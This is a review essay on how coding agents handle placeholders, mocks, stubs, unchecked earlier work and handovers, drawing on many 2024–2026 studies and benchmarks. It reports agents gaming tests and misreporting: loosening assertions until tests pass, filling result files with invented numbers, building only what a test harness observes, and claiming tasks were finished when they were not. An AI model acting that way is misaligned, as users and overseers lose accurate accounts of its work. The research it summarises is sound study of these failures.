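Before agents could look up a bug, researchers worried that a TODO comment would make a model write worse code. *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?* (OBrien, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly continued whatever code it was given. The researchers took 380 TODO comments from functions in public Python projects, removed each function's body and had Copilot rewrite it from each of three prompts. The first contained the function's first line and its docstring, a short description of what the function does. The second added the TODO comment, and the third added the same comment without the word "TODO". The researchers then read the new code to see whether it still had the shortcoming the comment described, but they didn't test whether it worked.

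Copilot avoided the shortcoming in 82 cases with the docstring alone, 66 with the full comment and 99 with the word "TODO" removed from the comment. In one case, Copilot wrote a parallel executor when the comment was "parallel executor" but not when it was "TODO: parallel executor". OBrien and colleagues attribute this to Copilot's training data. Code near a TODO usually lacks what the TODO describes, so a model that imitates that code will make the same omission.

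Adding the full comment brought the shortcoming back in 29 of the 82 cases that Copilot had handled well from the docstring. This is the study's headline 35%, which one of its summary lines wrongly applies to all 380 comments. The shortened comment, without the word "TODO", also lost 23 of the 82, so some of these losses may have had little to do with the word. The gains differed more, with 13 new repairs from the full comment and 40 from the shortened one. Keeping the word seems to have done harm mainly by preventing Copilot from using the rest of the comment as an instruction.

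Of the 122 comments that Copilot addressed from the docstring or the shortened comment, 66% named a concrete action, such as "support sparse matrix". Copilot often failed to address comments that only complained or asked a question. This pattern agrees with the standard that Wang and colleagues set for human readers, but OBrien and colleagues labeled the comments after sorting them by result, so they described the pattern without testing whether wording affects the result.

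Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current agents. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) is the closest study, and it covers 24 open models, many of them small. Each model had to complete a function that had another function above it. When the upper function contained only `# TODO: implement` and a statement that does nothing, the median model copied the TODO line in 98% of tasks. In real files from GitHub, where the developers had gone on to write working code, an unfinished function higher in the file raised the share of empty or placeholder answers from 0.5% to 7.1%.

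The effect disappeared when Zhang and colleagues put the task in a chat format and let the models answer freely. Coding agents work in a chat format, so they are probably much less likely than the old Copilot to copy a TODO just because it is nearby. Repeating the experiment properly would require giving an agent the whole repository and leaving the original function in place, because about a third of the comments that Copilot never resolved referred to nearby code, as in "fix next line", that had been deleted for the experiment.

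## Mocks, stubs and placeholder values in agents' code

Most stand-ins have no TODO comment beside them, and many don't need one. A test for the invoice service has to run without charging anybody's card, so it uses a mock in place of the payment company, and the mock can stay as long as the test does. With the same mock, the finished service would mark invoices as paid when no money had arrived. An agent that tracks status has to distinguish these two uses. It also has to notice when a mock that belongs in a test returns a value the agent made up.

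### How often agents add mocks

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) counted mocks in 1.25 million commits made in 2025. The commits come from 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects on GitHub, each with an instruction file or folder for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. Hora and Robbes attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author field named one, which gave them 48,563 agent commits. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it introduced a new name containing a word like "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy" into a test file. They checked 100 of these by hand and found 94 correct.

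Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' and 26% of others' added mocks. The study's abstract wrongly gives the last two figures as shares of all commits. Calculated from the study's counts, the shares of all commits are about 8% for agents and 3% for others. An agent's commit was therefore more than twice as likely to add a mock, but the difference came more from how often agents changed tests than from a preference for mocks.

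The preference also looks weaker within individual projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, it was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible effect. People may also give agents work that needs mocks, such as adding unit tests to code that calls outside services. And some of the "other" commits probably contain unlabelled agent code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

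Hora and Robbes also report that agents mostly used the type called a mock (95%), while non-agent commits contained a wider mix of mocks (91%), fakes (57%), which are simplified working versions such as a database held in memory, and spies (51%), which record how the code calls them. The percentages add up to more than 100% and seem to be shares of projects. If so, the wider mix may just reflect the number of commits, because non-agent commits that added mocks outnumbered the agents' by about ten to one and so had many more chances to include a rarer type.

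None of this shows whether agents confuse provisional and settled values. A mock in a test is usually settled. But a mock is useful only if it behaves like the real component, and a search for names can't show whether it does.

### Where the mock's answer comes from

*Executable but Unfaithful* is the better source on this. Its benchmark has 165 tasks from well-known open-source projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, the researchers took a working test suite, removed the mock objects, the stubbed responses, and the assertions about how the code should call the mocks, and asked a model to put them back. They tested six models on their own, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three agents that all ran on the same DeepSeek model (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). They deleted the real components from the agents' workspace, which put the agents in much the same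 position as an agent writing payment code before the user has a payment account.

The agents were good at getting tests to run. On the Java tasks, DeepSeek passed 44% of the tests by itself and between 71% and 89% inside an agent. They were worse at reproducing what the original tests had specified. *Executable but Unfaithful* scores this with F1, which falls when a model adds wrong entries or leaves out right ones. The agents averaged 84% on Java and 82% on Python for choosing which components to mock, but only 69% and 49% for the stubs.

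Models got a stub's concrete output wrong more often than any other part. The code under test shows which method it calls and which arguments it passes, and the surrounding lines often show whether the call should produce a value or an error. The value itself usually isn't in that code, because it depends on the situation the test is supposed to create. Running the test doesn't help much, since the error message usually shows that something failed but not what the stub should have returned. More time didn't help either, as the agents' average stub score on Python went from 49% to 47% when the researchers doubled the limit from five minutes to ten.

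These scores are somewhat harsh because they treat any difference from the original test as an error. If the original stub returned a price of 150 and the agent's returned 250, the test might be just as good. But some differences clearly mattered. In one test from Apollo, a configuration system, the stub was supposed to return "true" for one combination of application, client and namespace, and "false" otherwise. The agent's version always returned "true", so the test could no longer detect code that checked the wrong client.

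A made-up output can do more damage when the agent also writes the code under test. Suppose the agent doesn't know what the payment company sends back after a successful charge and guesses that it's the word "ok":

```python
def pay_invoice(payments, amount):
    reply = payments.charge(amount)
    return "paid" if reply["status"] == "ok" else "unpaid"

def test_successful_payment():
    payments = Mock()
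    payments.charge.return_value = {"status": "ok"}
    assert pay_invoice(payments, 120) == "paid"
```

Like the earlier test of the tax rate, this one passes whether or not "ok" is the right word, because the function and the mock contain the same guess. If the company actually sends "succeeded", the service will record every paid invoice as unpaid. The test confirms only that the function treats "ok" as success, which was not in doubt. The mock is settled and the word "ok" is provisional, but they are on adjacent lines and neither has a marker.

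### Loosened and missing checks

A failing test can show an agent that one of its guesses was wrong. In a task from the Zipkin project, the original test required the code to request a database's version exactly twice. Claude Code wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which passed but would also have passed with fifty calls. The agent could have counted the calls and corrected the number, but it removed the number, which left no evidence that the count had been in question.

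*Executable but Unfaithful* reports that this was common in the failures its researchers read by hand. Of the agents' flawed test suites, 67% in Java and 82% in Python had faulty assertions about calls to mocks, and the most frequent fault was a missing assertion. The paper suggests that agents weaken checks to get tests to pass, and the Zipkin case supports this. Its results on fault detection are less clear. The researchers inserted faults into the way the code called its dependencies, such as making a call twice, and the agents' Java tests caught between 60% and 71% of them. Tests written by GPT-5.5 alone caught 91%, but the agents were running on DeepSeek, which caught 69% alone, so most of the gap seems to come from the difference in models.

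In a larger study of missing checks, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files from the agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller set (*All Smoke, No Alarm*). In 80.2% of them, the added lines contained no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists or that the code called a mock. They defined a strong assertion as one that compares a result with an expected value or checks for a particular error or type.

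The 80.2% figure probably overstates how weak agents' tests are. It is based only on added lines, so a small edit to the setup of a thorough test counts as weak. In newly created files, where the added lines are the whole file, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex opened most of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects its tests. The data end in July 2025, and there is no comparison with human developers.

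*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares the assertions in agents' tests with those in people's. Its researchers expected a clear gap in quality but didn't find one. Only 14.63% of the agents' assertions were weak, which was more than for people but far below 80%. Another 11.58% followed patterns that the researchers' method didn't recognise, compared with 1.46% for people, so the true share of weak assertions could be higher. Both studies can be right, because Banik and colleagues counted changes to files, many of which had no assertion, while *Beyond Test Presence* measured the strength of the assertions that agents did write.

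Neither study's standard would have exposed the problem in the payment test, because the test's last line compares the result with the exact value "paid", which both standards count as a strong assertion. Finding the problem requires checking where "ok" came from.

### A placeholder key behind a canned reply

Stand-ins also end up in finished programs, as the placeholder key in DAPLab's journal app did. DAPLab collected its cases by building applications step by step with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit, up to November 2025. The researchers deliberately used the important features, recorded every failure from small display faults to crashes, and sorted several hundred of them into nine patterns. One pattern covers problems with outside services, including the placeholder key and made-up settings. Others include misunderstood business rules, duplicated code and poor error handling.

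The catalogue lists which of the five tools showed each pattern, but not how often they did or how many attempts went well, so we can't use it to estimate how common invented keys are. Claude and Cline were both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models have changed since.

It does suggest why a placeholder key might last. The first real call should expose it, but in the journal app the user saw a canned summary instead of an error. In a second case from the same kind of app, the code caught the error and logged it to the developer console, while the user kept seeing the message "Generating…". A handler that catches every possible error, the most common single problem Liu and colleagues found in AI-linked commits, can have the same effect.

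One placeholder can hide the failure caused by another. If an invoice service's payment call fails because the key is fake, and the agent has written a fallback that returns `{"status": "ok"}`, the service will mark invoices as paid without taking any money. A programmer looking for the fault would have no error message to start from.

Some fallbacks are reasonable. A shop might show yesterday's exchange rate when today's isn't available, and its owner may well want to keep that arrangement permanently. The fallback in the journal app was bad because it looked like a real answer. DAPLab concludes more generally that agents prioritize getting code to run over making it correct, and that they repeatedly suppress errors the user should see.

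### Invented data presented as results

Invented numbers are especially serious in scientific work, where the numbers are often the whole product. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on preparing earth-science data for agents, reports that when a download failed, some agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named as if they held a model's output. It also describes agents publishing synthetic climatologies (records of typical climate conditions) with high confidence, citing real datasets that the figures did not come from. These are worse than unmarked guesses because the variable name or citation falsely marks the values as real.

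The project's code checker now blocks random numbers used in this way, and *From FAIR to AWARE* reports that the rule has fired in practice. A tool that can't reach its source must now return a failure that names what is missing.

A made-up number may also be roughly right. In the same account, a model answered that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast, although the data supplied to it contained no such distance. The figure came from the model's general knowledge and was about correct, but giving it to the nearest kilometre made it look like a measurement.

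*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers from start to finish, reports that in several tasks the agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the required data files with hard-coded values, simplified formulas or curves fitted by hand, instead of finding the cause. In one simulation task, the program appeared to have every component the method needs, but the data for several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

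The benchmark's researchers think this partly reflects drift, in which the agent follows its original instructions less closely over a long run. The task format may also have contributed. If a task requires a complete table of numbers, an agent whose simulation failed has no obvious place to write "not computed". It can submit an incomplete table, which will probably fail a format check, or a complete one with made-up numbers. The agents in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* often guessed in a similar situation.

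Nobody seems to have measured how often any of this happens in ordinary software work. *PRBench* mentions "several tasks", and *From FAIR to AWARE* reports incidents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which diagnoses failures on 100 research tasks, says that results built on invented data are rare. There also appears to be no published rate for placeholder credentials in agents' pull requests, which would be hard to count partly because many placeholder keys are there on purpose. Projects often include a sample settings file with fake keys to show users what to fill in, and the text "replace-with-real-key" is correct in that file but a fault in the live configuration.

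### A library that the tests never used

A stand-in can be much larger than a single value. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's command-line agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. The original used React and the new version had to use Angular, both frameworks for building web interfaces. The instructions called for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a single large demo. The agent ran nine times on Claude Opus 4.7 and nine times on GPT-5.5.

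In some runs, the agent could run the researchers' 222 tests of the table's behavior while it worked, but it saw only each test's name and whether the test passed. In half of those runs, the instructions described the tests as a development aid and warned against treating them as the goal. The researchers then checked whether the library contained four of the table's functions (selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) and whether the demo application used them.

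| Model | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs with a bypassed or missing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the warning | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the warning | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

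In the run that scored 161, the agent had the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, the agent had built at least one of the four functions directly into the demo. The tests ran against the demo because a library of this kind needs an application to display it, so they passed whether or not the demo used the library.

Those 11 runs had 44 functions to check. Twelve were in the library but the demo didn't use them, and eight were missing from the library or present only in appearance. Ma and colleagues confirmed that the demo didn't use the first group by replacing the library's code with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after this change. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

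A demo is usually throwaway code, and the library was the part the user had asked to keep. In these runs the agents put working behaviour in the demo and left a stand-in, or nothing, in the library. Anyone who installed the library in another application would have found sorting missing or never tested. This differs from the tax rate case, where the agent had to notice a gap in the request, because here the user had said which part was meant to last.

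Agents that were given the tests did implement the tested behaviours, but they neglected whatever the tests didn't cover. Without the tests, agents still built real libraries, though each lacked between 33 and 74 of those behaviours. Claude wrote its own unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package in all three runs where it wasn't given tests, but wrote neither in the six runs where it was.

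These results come from one task, with three runs for each combination, and Ma and colleagues say it is still an open question how common the problem is. The difference between the runs with and without the warning is also hard to interpret, because the researchers removed some other guidance along with the warning.

### Whether the agent knew

In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent's reasoning included a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". This shows that the agent was working towards the tests, but not that it thought of the library as a stand-in. A plan to satisfy the tests could also have produced a proper library that the demo used, as it did in four of the Claude runs.

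The final messages varied in how wrong they were. One listed "selection/sort/sizing services" as delivered. Those services were in the library, so the message was literally true, but a reader would assume the working table used them. Another GPT-5.5 run reported standalone table components along with "222 passed", although the whole implementation was in a single 1,758-line file and there was no library folder. That error is harder to explain as the agent losing track of a detail, because it had written the file itself.

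Ma and colleagues consider both explanations. Developers normally test such libraries through a demo, so an agent that understood this and still bypassed the library was gaming a check it knew to be incomplete. But the agents describe a complete library so plainly in their final messages that they may not have noticed the gap. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the answer may differ between runs.

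In the cases of invented data, the agent is less likely to have been unaware that the values were made up when it wrote them. If an agent's simulation crashes and it then types numbers into the results file, both steps are in its log. But they may no longer be in its context when it writes the final message.

Users' complaints seldom come with logs, so they are useful mainly as case reports. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a user describes working at least 15 hours a day, mostly with Claude Code, on a program that analyses other programs. The agent kept using regexes for tasks that required understanding the code. The user told it to remove them all, but it left some in and reported that they were gone. When the user asked why, it gave what the user calls "some random reason".

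The user thinks the agent "secretly" left some of the regexes in place. It may have, but it could also have missed a few, as people do when they clean up a large file. Either way, it said it had removed them all, evidently without checking. The status of the regexes was clear, since the user had just said that all of them had to go. A single account like this shows that the problem occurs, but not how often.

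*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives the clearest record of an agent knowing that its data were stand-ins. An agent running on MiniMax-M3 was writing a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. Its web tool reported that the numbers in one source were in images it couldn't read, and that it could not "fabricate or estimate" them. The agent then supplied numbers itself. It wrote in a script comment that it would "reconstruct" average weight gains by "assuming a control baseline" of about 2,800 grams. From these and other inputs it calculated effect sizes and reported them as findings, including a "significantly negative" effect at the highest dose it described.

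The agent honestly labelled the step a reconstruction, some of its other inputs were genuine, and at one point it refused to fabricate, so the benchmark's researchers treat the case as borderline. But the reported effects depended heavily on the assumed figures, and readers could not tell this from the statistics. An effect size of this kind is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the measurements. If the spread were 200 grams, an error of 100 grams in one assumed average would change the effect by about 0.5. For comparison, the agent reported an effect of +0.29 at the lowest dose, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.94.

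That interval reflects the uncertainty from measuring a limited number of animals. It leaves out the chance that nobody measured some of the numbers, because the formula treats an assumed average the same as a measured one. Once the agent had done the arithmetic, the comment in the script was the only sign that part of the input was a guess, and a later program could use the result without opening the script.

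## Building on earlier work that nobody checked

When an agent reports a request as done, the next request starts from the code it left. If that code is wrong and nobody has checked it, later work inherits the error, much as the effect sizes in the meta-analysis inherited the assumed weights. The agent means to keep this code, unlike a placeholder, and treats it as settled, but its only grounds for doing so are its belief that the work is correct.

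Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured the effect of such errors over a long series of requests. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They call a request a silent miss when an agent submits it as done but hidden tests show that the work is wrong.

### How a chain works

Each chain is made of twenty consecutive requests. To build one, Cuadron and Gupta looked for runs of consecutive commits that changed both the tests and the code. They kept a run as one request if the developers' new tests failed before the change and passed after it. A Claude model then wrote the request from the tests, the commit messages and any linked discussion, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three families had to agree that the wording gave an engineer enough information to carry out the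 request. The developers' own changes also had to pass the hidden tests at every stage of the chain.

The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and starts with the repository as it left it after the previous request. It can read the files and the version history, and it can write and run tests. After each submission, a separate program runs tests hidden from the agent, covering that request and all the earlier ones. The agent never learns the results or that the requests form a chain, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed.

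Five settings separate the question of who wrote the earlier code from the question of whether anyone verified it.

| Setting | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent works through all 20 requests without feedback | How far agents get alone |
| Agent code and human code | The next request starts from earlier work that passed every hidden test, written by either the agent or the developers | Whether authorship matters |
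| Silent continuation | The next request follows a silent miss, and nobody mentions the miss | Whether an unnoticed mistake harms later work |
| Verified | After a miss, a message reports that verification failed, and the agent gets one attempt at a repair | What an outside check adds |
| Review | A model accepts or rejects finished work without knowing who wrote it | Whether an agent could do the checking |

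### How many chains the agents completed

Ten models, all released between May and September 2026, attempted every chain eight times in the autonomous setting. An attempt was complete if the repository after request 20 passed every hidden test in the chain. On average, 51% of attempts were complete. The last four columns of the table give the success rate on the next request, by the number of earlier requests still failing at that point. All figures are percentages.

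| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure on the way | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 95.8 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 93.3 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
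| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3 | 37.6 | 93.7 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2 | 33.3 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 75.9 | 66.5 |

Averaged over the models, the next request failed about 7% of the time when no earlier request was still failing. The rate rose to about 12% with one earlier request still failing, 18% with two and 26% with three or more. Agents seldom recovered by themselves, and only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. The harness doesn't seem to explain the results, since four of the models completed no more chains under Codex or two other harnesses than under the simple one that Cuadron and Gupta mainly used.

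### Small failure rates over 20 requests

The abstract of Cuadron and Gupta's paper contrasts the 51% with the 95% of requests that agents complete "one at a time". Elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 66 to 84% for individual requests, depending on the model, but in a different setting. No table contains the 95%. The closest match is the human-code setting, where agents did one request on top of the developers' correct code and succeeded 93 to 97% of the time.

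The 66 to 84% is for requests inside the chains, in the autonomous setting. A request there also counts as failed while an earlier failure remains in the repository, even if the agent did the new work correctly. This happened in 18% of all requests. The agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6%, so most of the gap between the two figures comes from how the researchers counted failures.

Comparing 95% with 51% also makes unchecked work look more harmful than the comparison can show, because the 95% is for one request and the 51% is for 20. If an agent succeeds at 95% of requests and each result is independent, its chance of getting 20 right in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 97% per request the chance is 54%, and at 94% it is 29%. The table's third column covers roughly that range, from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, and averages just under 40%. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in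 which an agent broke something and a later request repaired it.

Cuadron and Gupta found that chains had their first failure at a fairly steady rate, mostly between 3 and 6% per request. At that rate, an agent could fail in half its chains just because the risk adds up over many requests, even if no mistake made the next request harder. The table doesn't show whether mistakes do make it harder, because the chains with several failures may just be the difficult ones.

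### Whether the earlier mistake is to blame

When the earlier code had passed every hidden test, agents did about as well building on their own code as on the developers'. Depending on the model, they did between 3.6 points worse and 0.8 points better with their own. The comparison covers only requests that an agent could eventually get right, because its code had to pass the tests before it could serve as a base.

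The results were different in the silent-continuation setting, which used five models. After a miss, the models failed the next request's tests 22 to 30% of the time, compared with 4 to 17% after a verified success. Part of that difference arises because hard requests tend to come together. To remove this effect, Cuadron and Gupta gave three of the models the same follow-up requests on the developers' correct code. Kimi K3 failed 5.6% of them on the correct code and 25.0% after its own unnoticed mistake. The rates were 13.5% and 28.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 13.1% and 21.8% for Fable 5, though Fable 5's difference could be due to chance.

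This is the study's best evidence that an unnoticed mistake damages the work that follows. The effect is somewhere between 9 and 19 points, which is smaller than the headline suggests but still large for a single mistake.

In the silent-continuation runs, the agent still had the conversation in which it had made the mistake. When Cuadron and Gupta put the same broken code in a fresh conversation, Fable 5 failed 4 points more often, and Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about the same. Having the earlier conversation therefore helped little. The agent could see that it had finished the request, but nobody had told it that the work was wrong.

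### What the agents' own tests add

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%), and 59% of the silent misses came after a passing run. An agent that misreads a request will usually write tests with the same misreading, as with the guessed "ok" in the payment test.

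In an earlier set of runs, Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 misses and found at least 43 in which the agent submitted its work even though its output had last listed a test as failing. The same test later failed in the hidden check. Because the evidence was in the logs, these cases are closer to misreporting than to losing track.

Other failures were hardly the agent's fault. A model judge re-ran doubtful cases and concluded that in 795 of 4,787 failures, about one in six, the hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. These are the closest cases in BOBA-Bench to the guessed tax rate, because the request left something open and the agent had to choose. However, the judge's labels are only indicative, and other attempts at nearly all of these requests passed.

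### Settled work that looks provisional

In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure involved breaking something that had worked. The agents usually broke behaviour they had added themselves for an earlier request in the same chain, typically about three requests back. They no longer had access to the conversation in which they wrote that code.

One example comes from cleo, a library for command-line programs. In request 8, GPT-5.6 Sol added three decorators, labels above a Python function that change how the program treats it. Two of them could each register a command when used alone. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. The agent sensibly searched the version history for behaviour it should preserve, found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. Its redesign passed the new test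 but broke two tests from request 8. The agent had treated settled behaviour as provisional because it was new.

Outdated tests misled Fable 5 in another project, lkml. Request 2 had removed a colon from one output format, but the project's visible tests still required it. Two requests later, the agent noticed the failing tests and put the colon back to make them pass. Like a stale TODO comment, the tests made finished work look unfinished. Cuadron and Gupta chose both examples for clarity, so the examples don't show how often agents make this kind of mistake.

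### The same wrong answer five times

Earlier evidence suggests that an agent often repeats the same mistakes rather than making random ones. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, analysed 1,750 runs on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in public Python projects. The four models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all older than those in BOBA-Bench. Each model tried each bug five times, which accounts for 1,000 of the runs.

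| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs with a correct fix | Bugs with five submissions, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Mehta calls the last column silent semantic failure. In one such case, the correct fix was to remove a conversion from the astronomy library Astropy. In all five runs, Claude instead added a warning that the conversion would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. Wrong fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, but this is weak evidence of a consistent misreading because attempts at one bug naturally touch the same code. They were also more alike than the wrong fixes for bugs that an agent had sometimes given up on, which is better evidence.

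Agreement between sessions is therefore poor grounds for calling a value settled. If five agents independently pick 20% for the tax rate, they may all be making the same guess. Different models can also share a misreading. In BOBA-Bench, when two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions had been independent.

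In the remaining 750 runs, Mehta tested simple remedies by asking agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing, or to write a failing test first. Neither instruction improved the overall share of correct fixes. Mehta also gave each model ten bug reports, five times each, after adding the correct fix to the repository. The right response was to change nothing, but every model edited the working code in at least 60% of runs. The bug reports in this test were out of date, and the only evidence against them was the code itself.

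### Agents as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent would catch what the first one missed. They used 1,090 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations. Reviewers didn't know who had written the code, but they could run it and write their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

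The Claude, GLM and Kimi reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models caught more of them but also rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT reviewers accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37 to 52% of other models' wrong code, although nothing identified the author, probably because the misreading that led a model to write the code still seems plausible to it in review.

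The 53% depends on a test set in which half the code was wrong. Suppose only 9 in 100 implementations were wrong, roughly the rate of new failures in the chains. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, would catch about two of the nine and reject about seven of the 91 correct ones. It would be right about 86% of the time, but most of its rejections would be false alarms. Some errors were hard to catch, since the wrong code had already passed its author's checks, and some of it presumably failed tests that demanded more than the request stated, which no reviewer could have known. Even so, approval from one of these reviewers would be little reason to treat the code as settled.

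### One message from outside

In the verified setting, the agent was told that outside verification of its last submission had failed and that it should fix the repository, but not what was wrong. Cuadron and Gupta first sent this message to five models in the conversation where they had made the mistake, and the agents repaired 29 to 45% of their mistakes in one attempt. After a successful repair, agents failed the next request 3 to 12% of the time, about as often as after work that had been right from the start. After an unsuccessful repair, they failed it 23 to 31% of the time. The mistakes that agents repaired were probably the easier ones, so the repair itself may explain only part of the difference.

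Cuadron and Gupta then ran whole chains with a fresh conversation for each request and each repair. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1, and the gain was statistically clear for seven of the ten models. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test, by 3 to 9 points depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the fresh conversation, where the agent has to rediscover the work before it can fix it.

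Agents repaired more misses when the failure message was more specific. In fresh conversations, Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of misses when told only that something had failed, and 45% when the message also named the failing tests. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 13% and 37%. Naming the tests led to more repairs than sending the bare message up to four times, but it also led to more broken tests because the agents changed more code.

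Users benefit from trying a feature before asking for the next one. In the invoice service, the user would send a forged payment notice before asking for the revenue report. Testing would not help with the tax rate, which only the user or an accountant could confirm.

### When the next agent knows more

BOBA-Bench gives the agent no sign in a new conversation that an earlier request failed. The instructions even say that its work will be "checkpointed and verified", so an agent that finds earlier commits could reasonably assume they had passed. The benchmark shows that a later agent can't tell from the code alone which parts somebody has checked, but not that it would ignore that information if it had it.

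A further experiment gives some evidence that agents would respond if told that earlier work was unchecked. On 100 chains, Cuadron and Gupta sometimes told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed. There were more than 4,400 of these false alarms. The agents nearly always changed the code, resubmitting it as it was only about 1% of the time, and in about 97% of cases the code still passed. So they acted on what they were told about their work even when it was false. But the message also included an order to fix the code, and "this failed" is a stronger claim than "nobody has checked this".

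In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a request and a workspace where another agent had already attempted that request and wrongly submitted it as complete. They didn't tell the new agent whether the earlier work was correct, but it could compare the work with the request line by line. On the benchmark's software tasks, five models, most of them smaller than the leading ones, solved 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points fewer tasks this way than when they started from scratch. The inherited code was usually almost right, and half the workspaces already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests.

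The agents always looked at the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started again. Most of their failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the beginning. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the code, ran the visible tests, changed nothing and reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." From a clean start, it had passed all 11 tests that failed in this run. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. GPT-6 Sol was less prone to it. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, it identified the defect but couldn't repair it.

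In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) come closest to telling an agent which values are provisional and which are settled. They interrupted an agent partway through each of 75 tasks and had another agent take over, with 181 takeovers for each handover method. The successor received the repository, either alone or with a full log, a free-form summary or structured notes. The structured notes had fields for the changed files, the tests run so far and anything still uncertain. The instructions told the successor to treat all of this as historical evidence and to check it.

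| Successor model | Repository only | With full log | With summary | With structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% solved | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% solved | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% solved | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Each of the three records cut the median number of steps by 20 to 59%, but the gains in solved tasks were smaller. Those gains were statistically clear only for Devstral with either kind of notes. The structured notes did no better overall than an ordinary summary, so their field for uncertainty had no obvious benefit. However, these were small open models, and the notes changed many things at once. The earlier agents had also been interrupted, so their successors had less reason to think the work was finished. Li and colleagues also point to Recovery-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which extra context from a failed attempt could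 hurt the next agent.

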